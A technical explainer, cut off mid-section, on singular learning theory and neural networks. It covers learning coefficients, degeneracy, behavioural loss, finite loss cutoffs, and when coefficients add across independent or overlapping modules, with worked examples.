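# Modularity and the additivity of learning coefficients in neural networks

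## Learning coefficients and degenerate parameters

The learning coefficient measures how much room the parameters of a statistical model have to change before the model fits its data noticeably worse. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. In the 2020s, researchers trying to reverse-engineer trained networks began using the coefficient. Some have argued that a network built from weakly interacting parts, or modules, has a lower coefficient than one whose parts interact strongly, and that learning therefore favours the modular network. Their argument starts from the rule that when the parts of a loss depend on separate parameters, the coefficients of the parts add.

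### The loss landscape

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying it by matrices of numbers and applying simple nonlinear operations in between. The entries of those matrices are the network's parameters, and large language models have billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs match the data. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the parameters, with each parameter as one horizontal direction and the loss as the height.

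The bottom of a valley in this landscape usually contains more than one point. Networks are often degenerate, meaning that some parameter changes leave the loss, or the computed function, unchanged or nearly so. One source of degeneracy is the ReLU, a common nonlinear operation that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling the weights that lead into a ReLU and halving the weights that lead out doesn't change what the network computes. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) points out another source in attention heads, the units that move information between words in a language model. A certain pair of matrices in a head affects the output only through its product, so many pairs give the same head. Degeneracy makes a network's weights harder to interpret. *The Loss Kernel* (2025)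 notes that, because of ReLU rescaling, the absolute size of a single weight or gradient is not always meaningful.

The rescaling degeneracy exists almost everywhere in the landscape, and if it were the only one, we could divide it out and ignore it. But other degeneracies exist only at particular solutions. For example, if all the weights leading out of a neuron are zero, the weights leading into it can take any value without changing the network's output. This isn't true at a solution that uses the neuron. Solutions therefore differ in how degenerate they are, and we can ask whether this difference affects learning.

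Classical statistics mostly assumes that models are regular. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameters always give different probability distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere, and singular otherwise. The Fisher information matrix measures how fast the distribution changes as the parameters change.

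### Degeneracy as a rate of shrinking volume

Take all the parameter settings whose loss lies within ε of the minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks too, and the speed at which it does so is a measure of degeneracy. For loss functions that are analytic (equal to their own power series), Watanabe showed that as ε goes to zero the volume behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

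with a positive constant c, a rational number λ and a positive integer m. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and m is the multiplicity. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, which is to say that the model is more degenerate.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter w, confined to the interval from −1 to 1. If the loss is w², it stays below ε while w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the interval has length 0.0002 for the quadratic loss and 0.02 for the quartic loss. If the loss does not depend on w, the interval has length 2 whatever ε is, so λ = 0.

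With d parameters and the loss w₁² + … + w_d², the low-loss region is a ball of radius √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. The same value holds at any minimum where the loss rises quadratically in every direction, because stretching the ball into an ellipsoid changes the constant c but not the exponent. The learning coefficient is smaller when some parameters don't affect the loss. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet gave Filan the example of a model with ten variables whose loss is the sum of only eight squares. The minimum is then a two-dimensional plane, and λ is 8/2 = 4 at every point on it. Twice the learning coefficient is 8, the number of parameters that affect the loss, which is why 2λ is called the effective parameter count. It equals the ordinary count for a non-degenerate model and is lower for a degenerate one. It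 need not be a whole number, since a direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power counts as half a parameter.

The multiplicity m matters when the low-loss region has a more complicated shape. Let the loss be w₁²w₂² on the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1. The loss is zero on both axes, so the set of perfect solutions is a cross. The region where the loss is below ε has area 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε), and the second term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) gives a formula for any product of powers. Each parameter raised to the power k contributes the value 1/k, λ is the smallest of these values, and m is the number of parameters that attain it. For example, w₁²w₂⁴ has λ = 1/4 and m = 1. The general theorem builds on this case by using Hironaka's resolution of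 singularities, a result from algebraic geometry, which provides a change of coordinates that turns any analytic loss into such products near its minimum. After a correction for how the new coordinates distort volume, λ is again a minimum over fractions, so it is always rational.

The learning coefficient λ can also be interpreted in terms of information. When m = 1, halving a small ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so it takes λ additional bits to specify the parameters to within half the previous error, as Furman and Lau (2024) explain in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*.

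### Why counting curved directions is not enough

The rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is a simpler measure than λ, but it can be zero even when the loss depends on the parameters. At a minimum, the rank is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves upwards. In Murfet's example the rank is 8 and λ is half of that, 4. The loss w⁴ has a second derivative of zero at its minimum, so its Hessian has rank 0, although λ is 1/4. The Hessian in the cross-shaped example also has rank 0 at the origin, where λ is 1/2.

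Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, works through a statistical model with quadratic, quartic and free directions. Someone picks one of two coins and tosses it twice. The model has three parameters, the bias of each coin and the probability of picking one coin over the other, and the true distribution is that of fair tosses. If both coins are fair, it makes no difference how often each is picked, so the picking probability is a free direction. Changing the average chance of heads raises the loss, measured as the divergence from the true distribution, quadratically. If the coins are picked equally often and biased by equal amounts θ in opposite directions, the chance of two heads rises only from 1/4 to 1/4 + θ², and the loss rises as 8θ⁴. The quadratic, quartic and free directions contribute 1/2, 1/4 and 0, so λ = 3/4, whereas half the rank of the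 Hessian is 1/2.

The rank of the Hessian bounds the learning coefficient λ. A direction without curvature at a minimum cannot have a cubic term either, since the loss would then fall on one side. The lowest-order term along it is therefore quartic or higher, and the direction contributes at most 1/4 to λ. For a network with d parameters and a Hessian of rank r, λ lies between r/2 and (d + r)/4. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, proves the upper bound for a class of networks with polynomial activations, where d counts only the parameters left after removing the symmetries of the architecture. For a heavily degenerate network, the gap between the two bounds is wide, and second derivatives alone do not determine where in it λ falls.

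### The free-energy formula

The learning coefficient earns its name from its role in Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one parameter setting. It starts from a prior distribution over all of them and, after n data points, weights each setting w by the factor exp(−nL(w)), where L is the average loss per data point (here the negative log-probability that the model gives to the data). The total weight of a region of parameter space determines how probable the learner considers that region. The free energy F of the region is minus the logarithm of this total, so low free energy means high probability. Watanabe's formula gives it for large n:

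F = nL(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a term that stays bounded

where w₀ is the best parameter setting in the region. A rough calculation shows where the λ comes from. Relative to its value at w₀, the weight of a setting is close to 1 as long as its loss exceeds the minimum by less than 1/n, and it is negligible once the excess is many times 1/n. The total weight is therefore about exp(−nL(w₀)) times the volume V(1/n), and V(1/n) is proportional to n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Minus the logarithm of that product is the formula.

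If two solutions have the same loss and the same multiplicity, their free energies differ by the difference in λ times log n. The learner therefore favours the one with the lower coefficient, by odds that grow as n raised to that difference. If the coefficients are 4 and 5 and there are a million data points, the odds are a million to one, up to a factor that does not grow with n. This happens because a larger volume of parameter settings near the degenerate solution fits the data almost perfectly. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call this the principle of internal model selection.

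When the losses differ, the learner eventually prefers the solution with the lower loss, because n grows faster than log n, but this may take a lot of data. Suppose one solution has a loss that is lower by 0.001 and a learning coefficient that is higher by 40. Ignoring the bounded terms, the learner prefers the solution with the higher loss until it has seen about 530,000 data points.

In a regular model λ is d/2, and the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for choosing between models that includes a penalty of (d/2) log n for having d parameters. In the singular version, which *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) presents alongside the BIC, the penalty is λ log n, so the effective parameter count replaces the ordinary one. Under a technical condition on the variance of the log-likelihood,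 λ also determines a Bayesian learner's expected loss on new data, which exceeds the minimum by about λ/n. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020) restates this result.

Engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts one parameter setting to reduce the error on small batches of data. No theorem extends the Bayesian result that learning favours low λ to this method. Wang and Murfet call the link between Bayesian learning and stochastic gradient descent a hypothesis with some theoretical and empirical support. They add evidence from small networks trained to classify bracket sequences, a task for which two different algorithms fit the training data perfectly. When they altered the data to change the two algorithms' learning coefficients, the share of trained networks that used each algorithm shifted.

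λ measures how easily a given parameterisation can express a solution, so solutions with low λ, which people often call "simple", can also be complicated functions. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, construct a one-parameter model that outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is a trivially simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The simple function has λ = 1/2 and the lookup table has λ = 1/16, so a Bayesian learner in this model tends to favour the lookup table. Whether low λ coincides with simplicity in some more absolute sense for neural networks is an open question.

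### The local learning coefficient

The definition so far covers the whole parameter space, where the most degenerate global minimum dominates the volume. To study one trained network, Lau and colleagues restrict V(ε) to a small ball around its parameters w₀, chosen so that no point in the ball has a lower loss than w₀. The exponent computed in the ball is the local learning coefficient, and the ordinary learning coefficient is the smallest local value among the global minima. The local coefficient does not change under smooth, invertible changes of coordinates, because these multiply volumes by factors that stay between two positive constants, which does not affect the exponent. Measures of flatness based on curvature lack this property, because rescaling ReLU weights can make a minimum look sharper without changing what the network computes.

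Exact learning coefficients are rarely known. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) reports that broadly applicable formulas remain largely unknown even for three-layer networks. Lau and colleagues therefore estimate the coefficient by sampling. Starting from w₀, they run gradient descent with added random noise and a pull back towards w₀, and record the loss at each step. The estimate is the average recorded loss minus the loss at w₀, multiplied by n/log n.

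### Behavioural loss

Bushnaq and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, wanted instead to know how many of a network's parameters take part in its computation, hoping to describe the network without the rest. The training loss is poorly suited to this. Two networks can make different mistakes and still have the same average loss. If a path of constant loss joins them, the path counts as degenerate in λ, although the function changes along it. Researchers also often study networks whose training stopped before reaching a minimum, where the local learning coefficient is not defined.

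Their remedy is the behavioural loss, which compares a changed network with the original one and leaves the correct answers out of it:

L_B(w) = (1/n) Σ ‖f(x; w) − f(x; w₀)‖²

Here f(x; w) is the network's output on input x, and the sum runs over the n inputs in the data. The original parameters w₀ have behavioural loss zero, so they are a global minimum. Any other setting with behavioural loss zero gives the same output on every input in the data. The loss defines a landscape in which volume measures how much the parameters can change without changing the function. It is not used for training.

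The behavioural coefficient can be lower than the training coefficient, although Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that it never is. They reason that zero behavioural loss is a stricter requirement than equal training loss, but λ also depends on how fast the loss rises away from the minimum. For example, a network with one parameter, output w² and target −1 has training loss (w² + 1)². This exceeds its minimum by 2w² + w⁴, which gives λ = 1/2. The behavioural loss relative to the network at w = 0 is w⁴, which gives λ = 1/4. A coefficient from one landscape therefore cannot replace a coefficient from the other or safely bound it.

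Language models output probabilities, so the natural counterpart of the squared difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses it to measure volumes around networks that are far from any minimum.

### A finite cutoff

One difficulty remains, and it lies in the limit ε → 0. That limit corresponds to infinite data. A network after finite training is, on the view of Bushnaq and colleagues, an algorithm plus some noise, and a little noise is enough to give a free direction a slight curvature. In the limit, a slightly curved direction counts for as much as a steep one. They therefore keep ε at a finite value, the loss cutoff, below which two parameter settings count as the same, and define

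λ(ε) = d log V(ε) / d log ε

The learning coefficient at a loss cutoff ε, written λ(ε), is the slope of log-volume against log-loss at ε. It tends to the usual λ as ε goes to zero. The effective parameter count at that cutoff is 2λ(ε), computed from the behavioural loss.

Their example is the loss c²w² + w⁴ with c much smaller than 1, a quartic valley with a faint quadratic term. The two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴, so the behaviour changes at a loss of about c⁴. Well above that, the quartic term dominates, the low-loss interval has length about 2ε^(1/4), and λ(ε) is close to 1/4. Well below it, the condition is roughly c²w² < ε, the length is about 2√ε/c, and λ(ε) is close to 1/2. (Bushnaq and colleagues print c^(1/4) for the crossover and 2√ε/c² for the length; both are slips, and neither affects the values of λ.) Solving the quadratic equation for w² gives the whole curve:

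λ(ε) = ¼ (1 + 1/√(1 + 4ε/c⁴))

For c = 0.1 the crossover lies near a loss of 0.0001:

| Cutoff ε | Length V(ε) | λ(ε) | Effective parameters 2λ(ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.617 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 0.0001 | 0.157 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 0.000001 | 0.020 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The same parameter can count as half a parameter or a whole one, depending on the cutoff below which one ignores differences in loss. Bushnaq and colleagues leave the cutoff open and suggest choosing it to suit the question. For instance, someone comparing networks trained from different random starting points might use the typical difference in loss between them.

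Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found no clear gap between the directions that matter and the rest in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. Such a gap would have kept the count stable over a wide range of cutoffs. Their quadratic approximation to the sampling estimate in effect counts the directions whose curvature exceeds a cutoff. When they lowered this cutoff a hundredfold, the count for a typical component of the model rose about fifteenfold and showed no sign of levelling off. An effective parameter count for such a model therefore means little unless the cutoff is reported with it.

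## Why learning coefficients add over independent parameter blocks

The exact learning coefficient of a large model is easier to find when the loss splits into parts that depend on separate parameters. A parameter block is a subset of the parameters that we treat as one unit. Two blocks are independent if the loss is the sum of two terms, each depending on only one of the blocks.

### The addition theorem

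Let u stand for the parameters of one block and v for those of the other, and let K be the loss minus its minimum. The theorem concerns losses of the form

K(u, v) = K₁(u) + K₂(v)

Both terms must be analytic, never negative, and zero somewhere. Each block must vary within its own bounded region, whatever the other block does, and the prior must be a product φ₁(u)φ₂(v). If K₁ has learning coefficient λ₁ and multiplicity m₁, and K₂ has λ₂ and m₂, then K has

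λ = λ₁ + λ₂ and m = m₁ + m₂ − 1

For example, u² + v⁴ has λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 and m = 1. With more than two blocks, we apply the rule repeatedly, so the coefficients add, and so do the values of m − 1. Effective parameter counts, which are 2λ, add like ordinary parameter counts.

Lin proves the theorem in a few lines. The proof uses the integral Z(n) of exp(−nK) over all parameters, weighted by the prior. This is the total weight from the free-energy formula with the minimum loss taken out, and for large n

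log Z(n) = −λ log n + (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

The exponential of a sum is a product, so exp(−nK) equals exp(−nK₁) times exp(−nK₂). The first factor depends only on u and the second only on v, and the region and the prior split in the same way. The integral therefore factorises into Z₁(n)Z₂(n), and its logarithm is

log Z(n) = −(λ₁ + λ₂) log n + (m₁ + m₂ − 2) log log n + a bounded term

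Since log n and log log n grow at different rates, the coefficients of each must be equal in the two formulas, so λ = λ₁ + λ₂ and m − 1 = m₁ + m₂ − 2.

The same result follows from volumes. If the total loss is below ε, then each term is below ε. Conversely, if each term is below ε/2, then the total is below ε. The volume V(ε) of the low-loss region therefore satisfies

V₁(ε/2) V₂(ε/2) ≤ V(ε) ≤ V₁(ε) V₂(ε)

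Both ends shrink like ε^(λ₁+λ₂) (log 1/ε)^(m₁+m₂−2), up to a constant factor, so V(ε) must do so too.

Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, proves the theorem for any number of blocks by resolving singularities, which makes λ the smallest of a list of fractions. Each fraction's numerator is a sum with one term per block. Its denominator is the exponent of the block whose loss dominates near the solution, which is no larger than any other block's exponent. Each fraction is therefore at least the sum of the blocks' own fractions, which is at least the sum of their coefficients. Aoyagi then shows that some fraction equals the sum of the coefficients.

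At a finite loss cutoff ε, the coefficients add only approximately. For example, two copies of the loss c²w² + w⁴ with c = 0.1 each have λ(ε) = 0.36 at a cutoff of 0.0001. These sum to 0.72, but a direct calculation for the pair gives 0.75. The two losses together can't exceed 0.0001, so each copy is usually at a smaller loss, where its λ(ε) is higher. The discrepancy disappears when both volumes are pure powers of ε.

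### Lin's factor of two

Lin states the theorem for ideals, using thresholds that are twice the learning coefficients. The ideal generated by functions f₁, …, f_r of the parameters is the set of all combinations h₁f₁ + … + h_r f_r, where the coefficients h are analytic functions. The corresponding loss is f₁² + … + f_r². The learning coefficient λ measures how the low-loss volume shrinks with this loss, and Lin's threshold measures how it shrinks with the square root of the loss. A volume proportional to ε^λ is proportional to (√ε)^(2λ), so the threshold is 2λ, the effective parameter count.

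Lin works with ideals because an ideal's threshold does not depend on which functions generate it. For instance, f₁ and f₂ generate the same ideal as f₁ and f₂ + f₁², so the losses f₁² + f₂² and f₁² + (f₂ + f₁²)² have the same λ. Changing the generators can often turn a loss that mixes parameters from different blocks into a sum over independent blocks without changing λ.

Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, rely on Lin's rules to find exact coefficients for factor analysis, a method that explains the correlations among p observed variables by k hidden factors. If the data really come from r factors, with r no larger than k, then for typical parameter values

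λ = [p(k + 2) + r(p − k + 1)] / 4

A two-factor model of ten variables has a learning coefficient λ of 12.25 when the data come from a single factor, compared with 14.5 for a regular model of the same dimension. If a researcher fits one such model to each of two unrelated sets of measurements, the probability of all the data is the product of the two models' probabilities. The divergence from the truth is therefore the sum of the two models' divergences, and the learning coefficients also add, giving λ = 24.5 for the pair.

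### The conditions of the theorem

The requirement that neither term be negative is easy to meet. If a loss splits into two terms with separate parameters, its minimum is the sum of their minima, so we can subtract each minimum from its own term. Without the requirement, the theorem fails because the terms can cancel. For example, u₁² + u₂² − v₁² − v₂² has λ = 1, although each pair of squares has λ = 1 and addition would give 2. The function is zero on a three-dimensional cone in four-dimensional space, and the volume where its absolute value is below ε is proportional to ε. In general, λ cannot exceed 1 if a function vanishes on a surface with one dimension fewer than the space. Saito (2007) notes that the real threshold may exceed 1 when the set of zeros has at least two fewer dimensions than the space. For instance, u₁² + u₂² + v₁² + v₂² is zero only at the origin and has λ = 2.

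This also limits which results we can use from algebraic geometry, since most of them concern complex numbers. Over the complex numbers, a sum of squares has zeros away from the origin, and, as Aoyagi points out, thresholds are at most one.

The condition on the prior seldom matters. If a smooth prior is positive at every solution, then near the solutions it lies between two positive constants. Replacing it with a constant, which is a product, therefore changes neither λ nor m. A prior that vanishes at a solution can change the coefficient. For the loss u² + v², the theorem gives λ = 1, but with a prior proportional to |u − v| the coefficient is 3/2, because the prior puts less weight near the solution.

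Restrictions that tie the blocks together can also change the coefficient if the solution lies on the boundary of the permitted region. Lin computes the threshold of the function xy² on two triangles with a corner at the origin. The threshold is 2/3 on the triangle where x is smaller than y, and 1/2 on the one where y is smaller. If the solution is in the interior, the shape of the region does not affect the coefficient, and the theorem also holds for local learning coefficients.

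### Products of losses

Lin's companion rule extends the formula for products of powers to any loss of the form K₁(u)K₂(v). The product's learning coefficient is the smaller of λ₁ and λ₂, and its multiplicity is that of the factor with the smaller coefficient. If the coefficients are equal, the multiplicities add.

The proof uses another integral, that of K^(−z) over the parameters. K^(−z) is large near the solutions, and λ is the value of z at which the integral first becomes infinite as z increases from zero. For K = w² on the interval from −1 to 1, the integral is 2/(1 − 2z), which becomes infinite at z = 1/2. The multiplicity is the power of the factor in the denominator that vanishes there, in this case 1. When K is a product of functions of two independent parameter blocks, the integral is the product of the two blocks' integrals, and it becomes infinite as soon as one of them does.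 If both become infinite at the same z, their multiplicities add.

Intuitively, a product is zero whenever either factor is, so the more degenerate factor determines how fast the volume shrinks. Products arise when parameters act one after another. Graziani gives the example of a network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output, whose activation raises its input to the power r, with r at least 2. With input weight a and output weight b, the network computes b·aʳ·xʳ. If the correct output is zero, the loss is proportional to b²a^(2r), and λ is the smaller of 1/2 and 1/(2r), which is 1/(2r). For any other target that the network can produce, λ is 1/2.

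The product rule also requires separate parameters. *Classification of Real Hyperplane Singularities by Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Kosta and Windisch, 2024) gives a formula for products of linear expressions that may share variables. For each set where some of the factors vanish together, the formula divides the set's codimension (the number of independent equations that define it) by the total power of those factors, and λ is the smallest of these ratios. For a²b²(a + b)², the ratio is 1/2 on each of the three lines where one factor vanishes. At the origin, which has codimension 2, all three factors vanish and their total power is 6, so the ratio is 2/6. λ is therefore 1/3, whereas three squared factors with separate parameters would have λ = 1/2. Kosta and Windisch also prove that the real and complex thresholds agree for these products, and they provide software that computes them.

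### Two modules with degenerate losses

Suppose a module takes an input x, multiplies it by a weight a and then by a weight b, and the correct output is always zero. Its squared loss is proportional to a²b², the cross-shaped loss, which has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Now put two such modules side by side, with separate weights and separate outputs. The loss is proportional to

a₁²b₁² + a₂²b₂²

if the two inputs have the same average square, and the addition theorem gives λ = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and m = 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. The four weights amount to two effective parameters.

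The multiplicity m matters at realistic amounts of data. With every weight between −1 and 1, the pair of modules has a low-loss volume close to πε(log 1/ε)² for very small ε, while a regular model with two parameters, which also has λ = 1, has a volume of πε. The pair contributes λ log n − (m − 1) log log n to the free energy. For a million data points this is about 8.6, compared with 13.8 for the regular model.

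The theorem reduces the problem to finding the coefficient of each block. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) presents the first algorithm that computes λ exactly for any polynomial loss in two variables. Earlier procedures of this kind never terminated on some polynomials. Adding the algorithm's outputs gives the exact coefficient of a model with thousands of parameters, as long as the loss is a sum of terms that each depend on a separate pair of parameters. Researchers could use such models to test the sampling estimators they apply to real networks, where they have no guarantee that the sampling has converged.

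### Comparing one loss with another

Few losses are exact sums over blocks, but many are within constant factors of one, which is close enough for the theorem to apply. By Lin's comparison rule, if K₁ and K₂ are non-negative losses on the same parameters, and K₂ ≥ cK₁ everywhere for some constant c > 0, then the learning coefficient of K₂ is at least that of K₁. Parameters with low K₂ also have low K₁, so as the loss threshold falls to zero, the volume of parameters below it cannot shrink more slowly for K₂ than for K₁. Two losses that stay within constant factors of each other therefore have the same λ and the same m.

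The rule lets us remove the data distribution from the calculation. Suppose a network's error on input x is p(w)x + q(w), where w is the network's parameters. Its mean squared error contains a cross term, 2pq times the average of x. But if x takes more than one value, the mean squared error stays within constant factors of p² + q². Aoyagi proves this for errors that are polynomials of any degree in any number of inputs. If p is w₁w₂ and q is w₃, the loss is equivalent to w₁²w₂² + w₃², so the coefficient is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for every such distribution of inputs.

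Aoyagi uses the same step to find the effect of biases (constants that a layer adds to its values) in a network without nonlinear operations. All the biases in such a network combine into one constant for each output, and these constants can serve as new coordinates. The loss then splits into a part for the weight matrices and a part for the constants. With H outputs, the biases add H/2 to λ, regardless of how many hidden layers have biases.

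Graziani applies the comparison rule to networks with polynomial activations. At some solutions, changes in the d parameters that remain after removing symmetries have d independent first-order effects on the output. The loss near such a solution is within constant factors of a sum of d squares, so the local coefficient λ is d/2. Graziani shows that λ is also d/2 where the set of functions that the network can compute crosses itself, if every solution that produces the function at the crossing has d independent first-order effects. In one example with a crossing, d is 8 and λ is 4.

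### Networks with separate outputs

A network meets the condition of the theorem if its loss is the squared error and it consists of modules with separate parameters and outputs. The squared error is a sum over outputs, so it is also a sum over modules, as is the behavioural loss. The modules may share inputs, since the theorem only requires separate parameters. But no module may use another's internal activations, because its error would then depend on the other's parameters. Connected modules need a different argument.

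In a language model, learning coefficients may not add even when modules affect separate outputs. The model gives each possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and Aoyagi shows that the learning coefficient λ does too. Suppose there are only two words, and each of two modules adds a constant to the score of one word. Raising one score has the same effect as lowering the other by the same amount, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1. If there is a third word whose score neither module can change, the two constants affect the probabilities independently, and λ is 1.

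### Networks with summed outputs

Modules often add their results into the same outputs. Let D₁(u) be the vector of changes in the outputs, over all the data, when the first module's parameters move to u, and define D₂(v) likewise for the second. The behavioural loss is proportional to ‖D₁ + D₂‖², which contains the cross term 2⟨D₁, D₂⟩, so the blocks are not strictly independent.

The coefficients still add if the changes that the two modules can make lie in subspaces that meet only at zero. In that case there is a smallest angle θ between the two subspaces, and it is greater than zero. The cross term is then at most 2 cos θ ‖D₁‖‖D₂‖ in size, and therefore

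(1 − cos θ)(‖D₁‖² + ‖D₂‖²) ≤ ‖D₁ + D₂‖² ≤ 2(‖D₁‖² + ‖D₂‖²)

The loss lies within constant factors of ‖D₁‖² + ‖D₂‖², a sum over independent blocks. By the comparison rule, λ = λ₁ + λ₂ and m = m₁ + m₂ − 1, the same values as when the outputs are separate.

Additivity fails when both modules can make the same change to the output. The simplest case is a pair of biases b₁ and b₂ that add into one output whose correct value is zero. Each bias alone has the loss b², with λ = 1/2. Together they have the loss (b₁ + b₂)², which depends only on their sum, so λ is still 1/2, not 1. For biases between −1 and 1 and a cutoff of 0.0001, the low-loss region is a diagonal strip with an area of 0.04. If each bias had its own output, the region would be a disc with an area of 0.0003.

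The upper bound in the inequality holds for any two modules, whatever the angle. The coefficient of a network with summed outputs is therefore at most λ₁ + λ₂. Overlap between the modules can only lower this coefficient, so overlapping modules are at least as degenerate as modules that don't overlap. This complicates the idea that independence makes networks degenerate.

If the subspaces almost overlap, the measured learning coefficient λ(ε) depends on the loss cutoff ε. Suppose the second module adds b₂(1 + 0.01x) instead of b₂, where x has mean 0 and variance 1. The loss is then (b₁ + b₂)² + 0.0001b₂². As ε approaches 0, both terms affect the result and λ = 1. At cutoffs well above 0.0001, the second term makes no difference and λ(ε) is close to 1/2.

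### Hidden neurons as modules

Individual neurons that feed the same output illustrate both cases. Suppose a network computes a₁σ(b₁x) + a₂σ(b₂x), where σ is the swish function, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and the correct function needs only the first neuron. In one solution, the second neuron is off, with a₂ = b₂ = 0. Changing either parameter of the first neuron raises the loss quadratically, so this neuron contributes 1 to the learning coefficient λ. Near this solution, the second neuron's output is approximately a₂b₂x/2, so it contributes 1/2. To leading order, small changes to the first neuron cannot change the output by a multiple of x, so the contributions add to λ = 3/2.

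*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* gives a bound with the same structure. It adds half the rank of the Fisher information matrix, which covers the neurons the function needs, to a term for the spare neurons. The proof assumes that the leading changes from the two groups of neurons are linearly independent, which is the subspace condition restricted to small changes. In this example the bound is also 3/2.

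The sum changes if the neurons can replace each other. If σ is the identity, both neurons can only produce multiples of x, so the loss depends only on a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ and λ falls to 1/2. Even the swish function has a solution with a lower coefficient, where b₂ = b₁ but the second neuron contributes nothing to the output because a₂ = 0. To first order, changing the second neuron's weights has no effect on the output that changing the first neuron's weights could not also produce. In suitable coordinates, the loss is equivalent to y₁² + y₂² + a₂²δ⁴, where δ measures how far the second neuron's input weight has moved. The product rule gives 1/4 for the last term, so λ = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 5/4.

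For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Aoyagi derives λ as a sum over groups of neurons. The derivation divides the input space into regions according to which neurons are active. Within a region the network is linear, and each group contributes the coefficient of a small linear network. Since the groups share their outputs, this sum is subject to the same condition, and special arrangements of neurons violate it. For example, take inputs between −1 and 2 and four neurons, two that switch on above 0 and above 1 and two that switch on below 0 and below 1, with output weights 1, 1, −1 and −1:

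f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) = 2x − 1

No two of these neurons are active on exactly the same set of inputs, so each forms its own group. Each has three parameters and one rescaling freedom, so its coefficient is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and the sum over groups is 4. But the first pair computes x and the second pair computes x − 1, so adding any small linear function to the first pair and subtracting it from the second leaves the output unchanged. The three regions of the input space impose two constraints each, one on the slope and one on the intercept, so the true coefficient is 6/2 = 3.

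## Free directions that interact and free directions that do not

A degenerate solution often has several free directions. How much they lower the learning coefficient depends on whether the parameters can move along all of them at once. Bushnaq and colleagues call free directions interacting if moving along one stops another from being free, and non-interacting otherwise. They later use this distinction to argue that modular networks are more degenerate.

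### The plane and the cross

Suppose a model has three parameters, w₁, w₂ and w₃, and its loss is w₁². At the origin, w₂ and w₃ are free, and changing one leaves the other free. The solutions fill the plane w₁ = 0. Only w₁ affects the loss, so the effective parameter count is 1 and λ is 1/2. Bushnaq and colleagues define the number of degrees of freedom as the ordinary parameter count minus the effective one. Here it is 3 − 1 = 2, one for each free direction.

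Now take two parameters and the cross-shaped loss w₁²w₂². At the origin, we can change either w₁ or w₂ alone without raising the loss, so there are two free directions. But once w₁ has moved to 0.5, the loss is 0.25w₂², and w₂ is no longer free. The coefficient λ is 1/2 and the effective parameter count is 1, as for the plane. This model has only two parameters, however, so its two free directions lower the effective count by only one.

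At a finite loss cutoff the interaction costs slightly less than a whole degree of freedom. If both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the area formula for the cross gives

λ(ε) = 1/2 − 1/(2 + log(1/ε))

At a cutoff of 0.0001 the effective parameter count is 0.82, which leaves 1.18 degrees of freedom.

Counting free directions can give one degree of freedom too many where valleys cross. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, in what it calls a very rough summary of the theory, describes a model with ten parameters and a one-dimensional valley of constant loss. The effective dimension is 9 in the valley, and the essay puts it at 8 where two such valleys intersect, because there are two directions in which to move. That would be correct if the two directions spanned a plane of solutions, but not if the loss is w₁²w₂² plus the squares of the other eight parameters. In that case, by the addition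 theorem, λ at the intersection is 1/2 + 8/2 = 9/2. The effective dimension, 2λ, is therefore 9, as it is elsewhere in the two valleys, and only the multiplicity changes, from 1 to 2.

### Fractional degrees of freedom

Bushnaq and colleagues note that two free directions can also give a fractional number of degrees of freedom between 1 and 2. One loss for which this happens is

K(x, y) = x²y²(x² + y²)

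The loss x²y²(x² + y²) is the squared error of a model with two outputs, x²y and xy², whose correct values are both zero. It is zero on the two axes, just as x²y² is, but near the origin the factor x² + y² makes it much smaller than x²y², so a larger region there has low loss.

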